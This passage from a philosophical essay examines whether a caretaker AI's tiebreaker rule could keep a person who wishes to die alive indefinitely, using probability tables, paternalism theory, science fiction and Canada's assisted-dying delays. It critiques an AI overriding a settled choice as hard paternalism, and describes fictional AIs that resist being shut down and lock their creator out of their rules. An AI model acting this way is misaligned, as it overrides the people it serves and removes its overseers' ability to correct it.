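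A caretaker AI would eventually have better evidence than ours, from the other people in its care, but it couldn't observe whether those who died would have changed their minds. Suppose it has looked after 1,000 people with wishes as old as Ilse's and let 400 of them die, choosing those whose wishes seemed firmest. In the following year, 60 of the remaining 600, or 10%, come to want to live. If only 2% of the 400 would have done so, the rate for the whole group is 6.8%, and for someone as firm as the 400 it is 2%. Before the AI applies the 10% rate to Ilse, it has to decide which of the two groups she resembles.

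## Testing whether the rule ever allows anyone to die

By our best estimates, waiting another year would harm Ilse about as much as she can expect to benefit from it. If the AI decides to wait, it will face the same question a year later with almost the same estimates, and it may well decide to wait again, and again every year after that. Ilse would then never be allowed to die, even though nobody had forbidden it.

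io9's *Why You Should Fight For Your Right to Die* imagines someone who has had enough of life after 500 years. If today's attitudes to assisted suicide still prevailed, the essay argues, the state would be compelling that person to live indefinitely. The tiebreaker could have the same effect without any ban on dying.

An overcautious rule can do only limited harm today, because everyone eventually dies. *Why Assisted Suicide is Wrong*, a newsletter essay, treats a suicidal person as having a depressed self and a non-depressed self, and argues that it is fair to doubt the depressed self's wish to die. One of its reasons is that "neither self will live forever", so the depressed self will eventually get what it wants, though later than it would like. Ilse has no such assurance, because she can die only if the AI's rule allows it.

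The rule could end up never allowing anyone to die because the AI runs so many extrapolations that at least one always produces an objection to dying, because a very long future makes even a tiny chance of recovery worth waiting for, or because the AI offers no real way to die later.

### When more runs make the AI stricter

Tomas also wants to die, and his case is much clearer than Ilse's. Each extrapolation run of him has only a 1% chance of opposing his death. If the AI lets people die only when every run endorses it, and the runs are independent, the chance that Tomas is allowed to die is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of runs. The middle column of the table gives this chance, and the right-hand column shows what happens if the AI instead accepts dissent from up to 5% of runs.

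| Number of runs | Chance that no run dissents | Chance that at most 5% dissent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 99.9% |
| 500 | 0.66% | over 99.9% |

An AI would probably let Tomas die if it stopped after 20 runs, but almost certainly wouldn't if it carried out 500, although nothing about Tomas is different. It is hard to see why investigating him more thoroughly should count so heavily against him.

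Accepting a little dissent solves this problem, and extra runs then help the AI tell Tomas apart from someone less settled. Suppose each run of another person has a 10% chance of opposing death. With 20 runs, that person would have a 39% chance of passing the 5% test. With 100 runs that chance falls to 6%, and with 500 it is below 0.1%.

The figure of 0.66% assumes that the runs are independent, which they probably aren't, since they all start from the same man. Suppose the AI builds ten models of Tomas's mind and carries out 50 runs on each, and that runs on the same model always agree. There are then only ten chances for a dissenting result, and all 500 runs agree about 90% of the time. Tomas gets his wish more often, but this is because the 500 runs give the AI no more information than ten would. An AI trying to detect path dependence will deliberately vary the models, the wording and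 the order of the arguments, which makes the runs more independent and unanimity less likely.

The runs might also be correlated because people differ. If 80 out of 100 people like Tomas have runs that never dissent, and each run of the other 20 has a 5% chance of dissenting, the average chance of dissent is still 1%. But the AI would find all 500 runs in agreement for about 80 of the 100 people. This would make a demand for unanimity fairly harmless, provided that the simulations contain no errors. If one run in 1,000 opposes death because of a random fault, the chance that 500 runs contain no such fault is 61%, and for 5,000 runs it is 0.67%. The AI could inspect each dissenting run and throw out the faulty ones, but it would have to inspect the endorsing runs just as carefully.

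None of this helps Ilse, whose runs really are divided. Suppose the AI needs at least 61 endorsements out of 100, and each run of her has a 55% chance of endorsing death. A fresh set of 100 runs would reach 61 about 13% of the time. If the AI drew a fresh set every year, it would have a 76% chance of letting her die within ten years, even if nothing changed but the draw. If it added the new runs to the old ones instead, the total would settle near 55%, and the AI would keep her alive for as long as her extrapolated preferences stayed divided. A defender might reply that the tiebreaker is meant for cases like this, but then the AI shouldn't also tell her that she can die later if she still wants to.

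### When a life can last for thousands of years

If a recovered wish to live is worth 10,000 to Ilse instead of 20, because she could enjoy thousands of years afterwards, a chance of 0.01% is enough to break even:

−1 + 0.0001 × 10,000 = 0

Even at 1%, the bottom of the range for Ilse, waiting would be worth +99, so the debate over whether her chance is nearer 4% or 6% would no longer matter.

The AI could hardly ever show that Ilse's yearly chance of changing her mind was below 0.01%. If someone had a 5% chance of changing their mind each year, it would be surprising if they were still asking to die after 59 years, since that would happen less than 5% of the time. To make a yearly chance of 0.01% look equally implausible, Ilse would have to keep asking for about 30,000 years. The AI could instead watch 30,000 people like her for one year each and find that none of them changed their mind,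 but if even a few did, it could not show that the chance was below 0.01%.

Any AI has physical limits, so no life would last forever, but this makes less difference than one might hope. Suppose Ilse could live for another 10,000 years, each year she enjoyed would be worth 1, and she has a 0.02% chance of recovering each year. The AI would keep her alive until fewer than 5,000 years remained, when the possible gain would be too small to justify another year. It would then let her die, after 5,000 years in which about 37% of people in her position would still not have recovered.

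One reply is that nobody has to accept such long odds. Burri assumes for simplicity that people are neutral about risk, so that a certain loss of 1 balances a 0.01% chance of gaining 10,000. She adds in a footnote that her main points also hold for people who are moderately averse to risk. That may be true of her patient, who has a one-in-ten chance of mild symptoms, but attitudes to risk matter much more when the odds are long. If Ilse valued gains in proportion to their square root, a gain of 10,000 would count for only 100 times as much as a loss of 1, and she would need a 1% chance of that gain, instead of 0.01%, to balance the loss.

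Another reply is that the value of a future has an upper limit, however long it lasts. With a limit of 200 the break-even chance is 0.5%, and with a limit of 20 it is 5% again. The limit could apply to how much a person's future matters to them now, so that someone who had already enjoyed 5,000 years would still have a full interest in the years just ahead. If it applied instead to how much good a whole life can contain, that person might have used up nearly all the value available, and the AI would have almost no reason to protect them from an accident. The first version makes sense, but someone still has to choose the number, as with McMahan's discount on distant years.

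The AI could also ignore very small chances. In the comments under his blog post *Making Suicide an Option* (2009), the philosopher Richard Chappell points out that nobody would sacrifice everything else "for the slightest chance at decreasing the risk of premature death". People accept a small risk of dying every time they travel. If we don't ask them to give up travelling, it seems odd to ask Ilse to give up her whole end-of-life plan for a chance of the same size.

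However, a small yearly chance becomes larger over a longer period. Suppose the AI ignores any chance below 0.1%, and Ilse has a 0.05% chance of recovering each year. If the AI considers one year at a time, it ignores that chance and lets her die. If it considers ten years together, the chance is about 0.5%, which it has to count. A 0.5% chance of 10,000 is worth 50, far more than the 10 she would lose by living through the decade, so the AI keeps her alive. The designer would have to fix the period in advance, and no period is a natural choice. A limit on the value of the future looks like the better reply, because it at least reflects something about what Ilse values.

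### When there is no way to die later

In Burri's model, waiting is attractive because the person can avoid a bad outcome by dying once it becomes clear. Without that possibility, the bad outcome counts too. Suppose it would cost Ilse 5. With a 10% chance of recovery worth 20, waiting is now worth

−1 − 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = −3.5

whereas it was worth +1 when she could still die later. The same year, with the same chance of recovery, has gone from being worth the wait to being clearly not worth it.

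A harm of 5 is also low, since it represents only five more unwanted years and Ilse might have thousands. The table shows how likely her recovery would have to be for keeping her alive to be as good as letting her die.

| Cost of a bad outcome | Break-even chance if she can die later | Break-even chance if she can't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5% | 24% |
| 100 | 5% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 98% |

So if the AI will never let Ilse die, it should make her wait only if it is almost sure she will recover. The irreversibility of death no longer favours waiting over letting her die, because a life she can't leave is also irreversible.

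A promise that the AI might break falls in between. If a bad outcome counts as a loss of 5, the promise has to be at least 78% reliable for waiting to be worthwhile. If it counts as a loss of 100, the promise has to be about 99% reliable. Ilse would need very good evidence that the AI will do what it says.

She would also need to know what happens if her runs remain divided, because the tiebreaker would then keep her alive again. Suppose that after a year there is a 10% chance that she has recovered, a 10% chance that the runs agree on death and the AI lets her die, and an 80% chance that they still conflict. Waiting is then worth −1 + 2 − 0.8 × 5 = −3, which is hardly better than having no way to die.

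Burri makes the same point with a hospital example. A doctor asks a family whether to start life support for a relative in a coma. The patient will probably either never wake up or wake with severe brain damage, but has a slim chance of a good life. The family has good reason to say yes if euthanasia will be available should the patient wake to a life not worth living. Without that option, they can't limit the damage from a bad outcome, and it may be in the patient's interest never to start. An AI that always refuses to let anyone die could therefore give people a reason to refuse its treatment.

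This is the most serious form of the objection because it undermines the reason for the tiebreaker, which is that the AI can correct a mistaken survival later by letting the person die. If the AI demands unanimity from 500 runs, or counts thousands of future years at full value, it will almost never make that correction, and a mistaken survival will be permanent in practice. A defender can still say that death is worse than an unwanted life, but not that waiting keeps Ilse's options open.

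### Whether being able to die is itself a burden

In *Against the Right to Die*, Velleman (1992) argues that a real option of dying later can harm people as well as help them, even if they never use it and even if nobody ever makes a mistake in using it. He draws on work by Thomas Schelling and Gerald Dworkin on how extra options can leave a person worse off. For example, a night cashier who can open the safe is a target for robbers. If a robber points a gun at him, opening the safe is the best thing he can do, but he would have been better off if he had never been able to open it.

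Velleman argues that offering a patient euthanasia takes away the possibility of staying alive by default. A dinner invitation does a milder harm of the same kind. Before it arrives, a person can simply be absent from the host's table. Afterwards they can only accept or refuse, and refusing may be worse than either going or never having been asked. Similarly, a patient who has been offered euthanasia lives by choice, and other people can ask for the reasons behind a choice. A sick person whose family is short of money and sleep might feel they need an excuse for living.

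Even without pressure from anyone, a patient may assume that their relatives would prefer them to die. Someone who can no longer do much alone may live mainly for conversation and friendship, and may fear losing both if others think it unreasonable to go on living. Dying could then become the best choice for a patient who would have been happy to live if nobody had offered them the choice. Velleman compares this to duelling in a society obsessed with honour, where men fight to avoid the disgrace of refusing, which they would not face if duelling were not an option.

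We can't avoid the problem by asking people whether they want the option, because that question already raises the subject. Velleman also doubts that a general rule could identify the patients who would welcome the option, since this depends heavily on how they and their families would react to the offer. A caretaker AI has an advantage here, because it could use its model of each person to predict their reaction. But once it became known that the AI helps some people to die, everyone else would know that they could ask.

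The argument matters for the tiebreaker because the harm of being offered the choice to die falls largely on people other than Ilse. She has already asked to die, so she has little to lose from the offer. Her neighbours may never have thought of their own lives as something to justify. Suppose there are 999 of them, and that each year the possibility of dying does each one a hundredth of the harm that an unwanted year does Ilse. Their combined harm is then about ten times hers. Someone could object to letting many small burdens outweigh a large one, but that objection doesn't show that the small burdens don't exist.

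In *Making Suicide an Option*, Chappell replies that people take their own existence so much for granted that they may keep doing so after a law gives them the option to die. He also notes that the social pressure Velleman describes exists only because many people don't share his respect for a life that depends on care. If they did, a patient would have nothing to fear from refusing that option. We therefore have to ask both what policy suits people's current attitudes and what attitudes they ought to have. An AI that looks after people for centuries could influence those attitudes, though that would raise worries about manipulation.

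The way someone obtains permission matters too. In *An Institutional Right to Die Neither Coercive Nor Immoral*, a prize-winning student essay, Klim accepts Velleman's concern as valid but points to Oregon's safeguards. Patients there must see doctors several times and sometimes have a psychological examination. They must repeatedly justify their decision to die, and nobody asks them to justify living. This is a good reply about official procedures but a less convincing one about families, who can pressure a patient without following any procedure.

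There is little evidence on how much people feel this burden. io9 cites a study of patients with ALS, a fatal disease of the nervous system, in which 94% had no desire for assisted suicide but 57% could imagine wanting it one day. This suggests that many people want to have the option available, but the study doesn't measure whether having it makes anyone feel unwelcome. In *‘Alive by default’*, Symons and Chua (2019) examine Velleman's argument and possible answers to it, and conclude that the question of unfair burdens needs more research.

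Even if Velleman is right, his argument doesn't support keeping everyone alive. He favours euthanasia in some cases, and in the 1992 paper he says he is far from a final judgment on the policy question. He opposes a right that patients can insist on, and would rather let doctors help when they think it right, without requiring them to. In *Against the Right to Die*, as later revised, he also accepts that people may refuse treatment, because nobody should drug or puncture them against their will. This lets some of them end their lives, and he thinks we have to tolerate any burden this creates. If Ilse needs a yearly injection against ageing, this exception would let her refuse it.

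Otherwise, Velleman's compromise does little for Ilse, because a single caretaker AI's permission to help her makes no difference if the AI always follows a tiebreaker against helping.

### Compulsory life in fiction

Novelists have imagined caretakers that never let people die. These stories show how a protective rule could make death impossible to choose without anyone intending it, though they aren't evidence of what a real AI would do.

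In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", which appeared in Astounding Science Fiction (1947), humanoid machines arrive in a small town under the motto "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". They begin as helpful servants but come to put guarding people above obeying them. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids* describes a world in which anything dangerous, exciting or new is forbidden. According to Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands*, the machines' inventor, Sledge, tries and fails to shut them down. They make him accept medical care, then blame a brain tumour for his claim to have created them.

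Near the end, in an excerpt that Galaxy Press reprints, another character hurriedly assures a humanoid that he is perfectly happy and that it won't have to operate on him. Once the machines treat unhappiness as an illness, no objection can count against their care. A caretaker AI would make the same mistake if it took Ilse's wish to die as proof that something was wrong with her. She could then never convince the AI that her wish was sound, no matter how long she held it.

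In his novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in 1994, Roger Williams imagines an AI that must not let humans come to harm through inaction. It saves a dying woman, Caroline, and makes her immortal in a paradise she finds meaningless. The closest she can get to dying is a "Death Contract", in which, according to Fandom's summary, the AI agrees not to rescue a person until the instant of death and then brings them back.

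The AI compares the harm of acting with the harm of not acting, and it has to act when the ratio falls below one. It has shut down hundreds of worlds with alien life because the aliens might one day threaten humanity, which its maker, Lawrence, calls "a very small risk of a very great harm". The same reasoning would keep Ilse alive for a 0.01% chance of 10,000. Williams also shows it working in the opposite direction. Caroline argues that, given unlimited time, everyone will eventually have the AI stimulate their brain's pleasure centres, never do anything else, and no longer really be human. As she speaks, the ratio for undoing the AI's takeover falls from 4.6 to 1.12, and it drops below one after Lawrence takes her side.

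Her point also applies to the tiebreaker. If an endless future makes a tiny chance of recovery important, it makes a tiny chance of permanent disaster important too. Suppose Ilse has a 0.01% chance each year of falling into a condition that she would hate but could no longer ask to leave. Over 10,000 years, the chance is about 63%. A calculation that counts only the good things that might happen to her in that time will always favour waiting.

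Lawrence can't correct any of this, because the AI has locked him out of its rules. Williams calls this Lawrence's real failure in a later commentary, *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*. A designer who wanted to be able to correct cases where the AI mistakenly keeps someone alive would therefore have to keep the rule correctable, as well as each decision the AI makes under it.

### A wish that stays the same

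Participants in a 2025 online forum discussion debated the same possibility. One worried about being trapped forever with an AI that had learned from humans to prevent suicide. Another replied that many people would make an exception for someone in a bad enough situation, and some would make one for anyone whose wish to die is clearly stable. The same participant thought it less likely than not that people who set an AI's values deliberately would lock in the strictest version of the rule forever.

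Another compromise, from an earlier exchange, is for the AI to refuse to help with anything that would have horrifying results but not stop people from doing it themselves. A critic asked how the AI would decide which results were horrifying enough. The compromise also lets Ilse die only if she can do so without the AI's help, and an AI caretaker that protects everyone from accidents may have already made that impossible.

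The exception for a fixed wish seems the more promising of the two, because Ilse could meet its condition by having a settled wish. She can't make 500 simulated versions of herself agree, or prove that she has no chance at all of changing her mind in the next ten thousand years.

The designer still has to decide how consistent the wish to die must be. If the AI asked Ilse every day and restarted the count whenever she wanted to live, a few good days a year could keep the count from ever finishing. This would require unanimity across days, just as the earlier rule required it across runs, and asking more often would make the requirement stricter. The AI would have to allow for an occasional different answer, as it would with Tomas's runs.

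## Deciding whose judgment counts while the question is open

Ilse may well have a settled wish to die. She has asked for the same thing for twelve years and has an answer to every argument the AI has raised. The tiebreaker would keep her alive anyway, because 45 of her 100 extrapolations oppose her death. Critics would call this paternalism. A defender might reply that the AI isn't overruling anyone, since Ilse's preferences are undecided and the AI is only waiting for her to make up her mind.

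### Who is undecided

That reply would be right if Ilse herself were undecided. Suppose she wanted in spring to die and in autumn to live, every year, and asked the AI to do nothing until she was sure. If the AI waited, it would be doing what she asked.

But Ilse has made up her mind, and it is the AI's models of her that disagree. Polling firms may likewise disagree about how a man will vote even though he has already decided. The AI could also doubt its models when all 100 runs endorse her death, for instance if it found a fault in the way it simulates memory. Waiting may be reasonable in either case, but the AI would be waiting because of its own doubts, not hers.

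A split between the models could still mean that Ilse is less certain than she sounds. To find out, the AI can run 100 models of her exactly as she is, with no added facts or arguments. (Yudkowsky calls her actual decision "ground zero".) If half of these models waver, she may be undecided, and the AI should ask her about it. If 97 of them ask to die, the split comes from the idealization.

### When a temporary check has no end

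John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to coerce them. But he thought a passer-by could seize someone about to cross an unsafe bridge and turn them back if there was no time to warn them. In his view this didn't infringe the person's liberty, because they didn't want to fall into the river. Where there is only a risk of harm, he thought a sane adult should be warned and then left to decide for themselves.

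In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg developed this into a distinction between soft and hard paternalism. A soft paternalist interferes only when a choice is not voluntary enough, for example because the person is confused, misinformed or under pressure, or while checking whether it is. A hard paternalist also overrides informed, voluntary choices. If the traveller already knows about the bridge and still wants to cross, only the hard paternalist keeps holding them back. Feinberg thought the standard for a voluntary choice should be higher when the possible harm is serious and irreversible, so a caretaker AI may examine a request to die much more carefully than a request for a haircut.

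The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a soft-paternalist argument for stopping a suicidal person whose state of mind is unknown. If the person is well informed and in control of themselves, they lose some time and can make the same choice again. If they are confused, the intervention saves them from an irreversible mistake. The argument for intervening is convincing in a crisis, when depression can distort a person's view of the future. It justifies a temporary intervention, in proportion to how serious the person's intention seems, until an examination settles whether the choice is rational.

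After enough checks, the AI will have little left to learn about whether Ilse's choice is voluntary. Suppose it initially puts the chance that her choice is voluntary at 50%, and uses a check that 90% of people making a voluntary choice would pass, compared with 20% of the others. If she passes once, the chance rises to 82%. It reaches 95% after a second pass and 99% after a third, provided that the checks don't share blind spots. The AI could reasonably insist on all three. If it then keeps her waiting for another thirty years, doubt about whether her choice is voluntary can't be the main reason. It is overriding a choice it believes to be voluntary, which is hard paternalism, even if it renews the delay only a year at a time.

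The AI could also cross the line by changing what it checks. Margaret Battin, a philosopher discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives five conditions for a rational decision to die. The person must be able to reason, see the world realistically and have adequate information. Dying must also spare them future harm and fit their most basic interests and commitments. A soft paternalist can check how Ilse reasons and what she knows, and many people in a crisis would fail that check. But if the AI substitutes its own view of what she should be committed to, it is no longer checking whether the choice is hers.

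Some well-informed version of almost everyone would have married someone else. A defender who says that no choice is fully voluntary while 45 idealized versions of the person oppose it would therefore have to conclude that hardly anyone has ever voluntarily married or chosen a career.

### Whether better predictions give the AI authority

If Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky thinks "that settles it". He thinks people are too unreliable at working out what their friends would want, and have evolved to be too eager to run other people's lives "for their own good". He wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred protested.

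Yudkowsky thinks AI needs different precautions. Suppose a genie tries to explain to Fred why his wish is dangerous, Fred angrily orders it to stop arguing, and the genie grants the wish. If the wish kills Fred, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between giving Fred the genie and shooting him. A caretaker AI might predict Fred's wishes far better than any friend could. It also need not have inherited our urge to meddle, although its training could give it a similar one.

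But being able to predict a choice doesn't give anyone the right to make it. A woman who can nearly always guess what her husband will order may order for him when he is late for dinner. Once he has arrived and asked for the fish, how well she can guess no longer matters. Prediction does give Fred's friend a reason to hand over box B, because they both want Fred to have the diamond and Fred is only wrong about where it is. Ilse isn't making that kind of mistake, because she knows what death is and is asking to die.

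The AI's predictions about her also conflict. If 99 of her 100 extrapolations opposed her death, the AI could at least claim to know something about her that she doesn't. With a split of 55 to 45, it would be overruling her based on a method that hasn't produced an answer. Uncertainty can be a good reason to decline to take part, as when a surgeon won't operate because a scan is unreadable, but it doesn't give the surgeon the right to stop the patient from seeing another surgeon.

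The AI should certainly tell Ilse what the 45 think. Suppose 30 of them oppose her death for reasons she has already heard and rejected, ten because of facts she didn't know, and five for reasons she can't understand even after long explanation. The AI should tell her the facts that the ten runs relied on and give her time to think about them. It doesn't need to keep repeating the reasons the 30 gave. The five are the hardest case, because Yudkowsky wanted even very distant future selves to be able to say "stop". That might justify a further delay while the AI tries to translate their reasons into something she can assess. If it can't, no one can tell whether they are wiser than she is or merely very different.

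Extrapolation is still useful. An extrapolated preference should override a stated one when the stated one rests on a mistake the person would readily admit, as with Fred's boxes. When the extrapolations conflict and the person has heard the reasons for each, they are better treated as advice. Ilse should then have the final say, since she is the one who has to live through the extra years.

### Arguments for overruling her

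Someone could argue that Ilse's future self is another person with a stake in the decision. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a boy who starts smoking knowing it may make him suffer greatly fifty years later. The boy hardly identifies with the old man he will become, and Parfit suggests that we could judge the harm he does to that man as we would judge harm to someone else. Similarly, a 500-year-old Ilse who would have loved her life might need protection from her 310-year-old self.

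The old smoker will exist and be ill, but if Ilse dies now, there will be no 500-year-old Ilse to regret it. On the deprivation account of death, the loss falls on the present Ilse, who is asking to accept it. If the AI keeps her alive and she still hates it at 500, a real person will suffer from the decision. So concern for future selves may count more strongly against the tiebreaker than for it. The future of someone in a crisis still matters, because they stand to lose it themselves, and soft paternalism already protects them while their wish is unsettled.

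Velleman (1999), in *A Right of Self-Termination?*, gives a deeper reason to doubt that the decision is hers alone. He accepts that we should generally defer to people about what is good for them, including whether their lives are worth living, but he denies that people are entitled to end their lives just because they would benefit from it.

Velleman starts from Stephen Darwall's claim that what is good for a person is what it makes sense to want for that person's sake. It follows that a person's good matters only if the person matters. Following Immanuel Kant, Velleman calls this more basic value dignity, and he thinks everyone has it as a rational being. Because dignity is not a benefit to the person who has it, that person has no special authority to judge it or give it up. He compares suicide for relief to selling oneself into slavery, which he thinks would be wrong even if the seller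 got a good price.

Frances Kamm replies that someone in unbearable pain could acknowledge the great value of being a person and still decline to go on living. Velleman answers that we can't weigh a person's dignity against their comfort, since their comfort matters only because of their dignity. However, he agrees that death can be justified in Kamm's example. Pain that takes over someone's whole life destroys their ability to choose any aim except relief, and he thinks respect for a person may then permit their death.

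Even if all this is right, it doesn't support the tiebreaker, because Velleman's objection would apply just as much if all 100 extrapolations endorsed Ilse's death for the sake of relief. He is also unsure whether he would forcibly stop someone, since an act can be wrong without others being permitted to prevent it. But he does think it is wrong to assist, which would give the AI a reason to refuse to help. His argument also may not condemn Ilse's choice. If she wants relief from boredom, she is trading her life for a benefit, but if she thinks her life is complete, it is less clear that she is trading it for anything.

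Dixit and Pindyck defended taboos against suicide as a remedy for overlooking the chance that things will improve. Burri would rather aim interventions only at people who make this mistake. Suppose that of 100 people asking to die, 70 have ignored the chance of recovery and 30 have considered it. A taboo puts pressure on all 100, so the 30 in effect count that chance twice. A society may have no better tool, because it can't examine everyone's reasoning, but a caretaker AI can. It could show the 70 what they have missed, relieve whatever is making their lives unbearable, and delay any decision until they have had time to reconsider. Ilse has already been through the figures, so she would not need the same correction.

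Cryonics means preserving people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Thau (2020), in *Cryonics for all?*, asks whether governments should pay for it, encourage it or even require it, and argues that considerations of autonomy count in favour of such policies. One plausible reason is that people who are revived can make further choices, including the choice to die, which is impossible once their bodies have decayed.

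This treats autonomy as a quantity to increase. But respecting a person's autonomy usually means letting them decide, even when their decision leaves them with fewer choices. We don't force people to study medicine, even though it would open up more careers. Compulsory cryonics would also impose less on people than the tiebreaker, since they wouldn't experience the time they spent frozen, while Ilse would have to live through every year of waiting.

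That difference suggests that the AI could offer to suspend her for a century, if it could do so safely. She would lose almost nothing by waiting, and even a small chance of waking to a life she wanted might be worth taking. She might well agree if she is tired of the sameness of her days. If she thinks her life is complete, she may refuse, and suspending her anyway would still overrule her.

### Whether the rule would forbid other permanent choices

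The tiebreaker relies on the premise that when a person's extrapolated preferences don't settle a question, the AI should avoid the mistake that nobody can undo. That premise isn't specific to death, so we should see what else it would forbid.

Having a child is permanent, but in a world without ageing a childless person can always have one later. An AI that applied the premise consistently would therefore stop anyone with divided extrapolations from becoming a parent. It would forbid sterilization wherever medicine couldn't restore fertility. It would also have kept Ilse's friends from leaving for another star. Hardly anyone would accept these results, so a defender of the premise needs to explain why death is different.

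The natural explanation is that only death removes the person who could respond to the mistake. A parent who regrets having a child can't undo it but can still change how they live. A sterilized person can adopt, and a homesick settler can make new friends.

| Choice | Can anyone reverse it? | Can the person still respond to a mistake? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Having a child | No | Yes |
| Sterilization | Sometimes | Yes |
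| Leaving for another star | Perhaps not | Yes |
| Permanently losing the ability to reconsider anything | No | Barely |
| Death | No | No |

This is a real difference, but it doesn't apply only to death. Suppose Ilse asked the AI to alter her mind so that she would be content with whatever happened and could never question it again. Someone with her name would survive, but that person couldn't judge whether the change had been a mistake. A defender could reasonably extend the rule to such cases. Ordinary life can have a similar effect if it lasts long enough. The woman Ilse was at 80 can't revise anything now, and after another three thousand years the present Ilse may be just as unable to.

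The larger problem is that the difference justifies more care by the AI but doesn't justify letting it decide. People usually make a will more formally than a shopping list, but they decide what goes in both. Competent adults may also refuse lifesaving treatment, as the justices assumed in *Cruzan*, even though they may die before they can correct a mistaken refusal. So the reply shows that the rule need not forbid parenthood, and it supports a demanding check on Ilse's request, but it doesn't show that the AI may keep overruling her once she passes that check.

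### Canada's postponements

Canada has spent more than five years on a similar question. In 2021 Parliament opened medical assistance in dying to people who were not close to death, but excluded those whose only condition was a mental illness. In the debate recorded by openparliament.ca, the justice minister, David Lametti, argued that with mental illness there is "always the possibility of improvement and recovery". He added that a wish to die may be a symptom of the illness or a rational response to it, and that the exclusion would give Parliament more time to reflect.

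The Senate wanted the exclusion to end after 18 months, but the House of Commons made it two years, according to the Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-62*. The end date was therefore 17 March 2023. Parliament later moved it to March 2024, then to 17 March 2027. The Department of Justice's *Technical Briefing Deck* attributes the last delay to a parliamentary committee's finding that the medical system wasn't prepared. Seven provinces and all three territories had said they weren't ready and asked for an indefinite pause, as a speaker noted in the debate on openparliament.ca's *C 62*.

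In June 2026 another committee recommended excluding this group indefinitely, and on 7 October the new justice minister, Sean Fraser, agreed. He cited poor access to mental health services and a lack of consensus about when mental illness is beyond remedy (Van Dyk, *Liberals to exclude people who solely suffer from mental illness from MAID*, 2026). On 27 October the government introduced Bill C-41, which would remove the exclusion's end date (Department of Justice, *Bill C-41*, 2026). The bill passed its second reading on 17 November by 225 votes to 89 and went to the justice committee (Horizon, *Assisted-dying legislation advances in Parliament amid controversy over safeguards*, 2026). It had not become law by early December 2026, so the exclusion was still due to end in March 2027.

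Three senators on the 2026 committee rejected its conclusions. In their *Dissenting Report* (Moodie, Wallin and Wells, 2026), they objected that more than two-thirds of the 44 witnesses already publicly opposed extending access, and that the committee heard little from clinicians who assess such requests. They wanted the government to ask the Supreme Court to clarify the law. In *Breaking down Bill C-41*, Magennis and Carlson (2026) object that an exclusion Parliament introduced as temporary would last until a future Parliament changed it.

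Defenders of a permanent exclusion answer that psychiatrists can't reliably predict who will recover. openparliament.ca's *An Act to amend the Criminal Code (medical assistance in dying)* summarizes the debate on an earlier bill, in which they argued that many patients recover with time and support. They also argued that it was contradictory to treat hopelessness as a cry for help in suicide prevention but as grounds for an assisted death elsewhere. These are serious arguments, and someone who accepts them may well think Canada is deciding correctly. The exclusion also limits what doctors may do without giving anyone the power to keep people alive indefinitely, and voters can replace the politicians who maintain it.

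Bill C-41 takes a different approach to people with illnesses such as Alzheimer's disease. In provinces that choose to allow it, they could request an assisted death in advance, setting out the circumstances in which it would take place after they have lost the capacity to consent (Aiello, 2026, *Liberals table bill restricting access to MAID for mental illness*). The law would let a person's present judgment govern what happens to a later self who can no longer confirm it, while people with only a mental illness couldn't act on their present judgment.

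The reasons for Canada's delays also differ in whether time can resolve them. A health system can train staff and then report that it is ready. But if the reason is that recovery is always possible, that reason will still apply at every deadline. An AI that gave Ilse that reason every year would already have decided to keep her alive, and it should openly defend the decision as hard paternalism instead of telling her that the question is still open.

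## Setting limits on how long the rule may keep someone alive

If a caretaker AI is to keep Ilse alive only for a while, it needs a rule for when to stop. The designers could set a date, count her requests, make the AI justify each further delay, or give someone else the decision. Many of these limits are weaker than they look, because the AI itself measures the things they depend on.

### When another year stops being worthwhile

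The simplest stopping rule is to apply the option-value formula afresh each year and stop once the expected gain no longer exceeds the cost.

Suppose Ilse's chance of recovering her wish to live is 10% in the first year and halves after every year in which she doesn't recover it. An unwanted year has a value of -1, as before. The table shows the value of waiting through each year if a recovery is worth 20, and if it is worth 10,000, as it might be in a very long life.

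| Year | Chance of recovery | Value with a gain of 20 | Value with a gain of 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | +1 | +999 |
| 2 | 5% | 0 | +499 |
| 3 | 2.5% | −0.5 | +249 |
| 10 | 0.0195% | about −1 | +0.95 |
| 11 | 0.0098% | about −1 | −0.02 |

With a gain of 20, waiting is worthwhile in the first year, breaks even in the second and does more harm than good in the third. With a gain of 10,000, it is worthwhile for ten years. Of 1,000 people like Ilse, 855 would still want to die after two years, and about 42 of them would recover over the next eight. The other 813 would have lived through eight more years they didn't want. If the yearly chance of recovery never falls below 0.02%, a gain of 10,000 makes every year of waiting worth at least +1, so the rule would require waiting indefinitely.

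As long as the chance keeps falling, the AI only has to look one year ahead. A longer plan's value is the sum of its years' values, each multiplied by the chance that Ilse is still waiting when that year begins. With a gain of 20, the third year is worth −0.5, the fourth −0.75, and the fifth even less, so no later year can make up for the third year's loss.

This is no longer true if the chance might rise. Suppose it is 2% this year and next year but 40% in the third year, when a message from her friends is due. The first year alone is worth −0.6, but the three-year plan is worth about +5.5. An AI that looked only one year ahead would let her die before the message came. It should therefore look further ahead when it can name an event that would raise the chance and its date. A vague hope that something will turn up has no date, so it could justify waiting forever.

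The halving is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. When the AI thought Ilse's yearly chance was either 10% or 4%, its estimate took 25 years to fall to 5% and could never fall below 4%. With a gain of 30 instead of 20, the break-even chance would be 3.3%, so the AI would never stop keeping her alive.

It also matters when the count begins. If Ilse's chance was 10% when she first asked to die and has halved every year since, it is now about 0.002%, and even a gain of 10,000 doesn't justify another year. But if the AI goes back to 10% each time it runs new extrapolations, it will always treat her as if she were in the first year.

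The AI can check its forecasts against what happens to the other people in its care. If the forecasts are right, about 100 of every 1,000 people should recover in the first year, 45 in the second and 21 in the third. If only 30 recover in the first year, the AI is making people wait for recoveries that mostly don't happen. It is also a bad sign if the AI's estimates always come out just above the break-even point.

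The cost of waiting would almost disappear if Ilse agreed to be suspended.

### Waiting periods in today's laws

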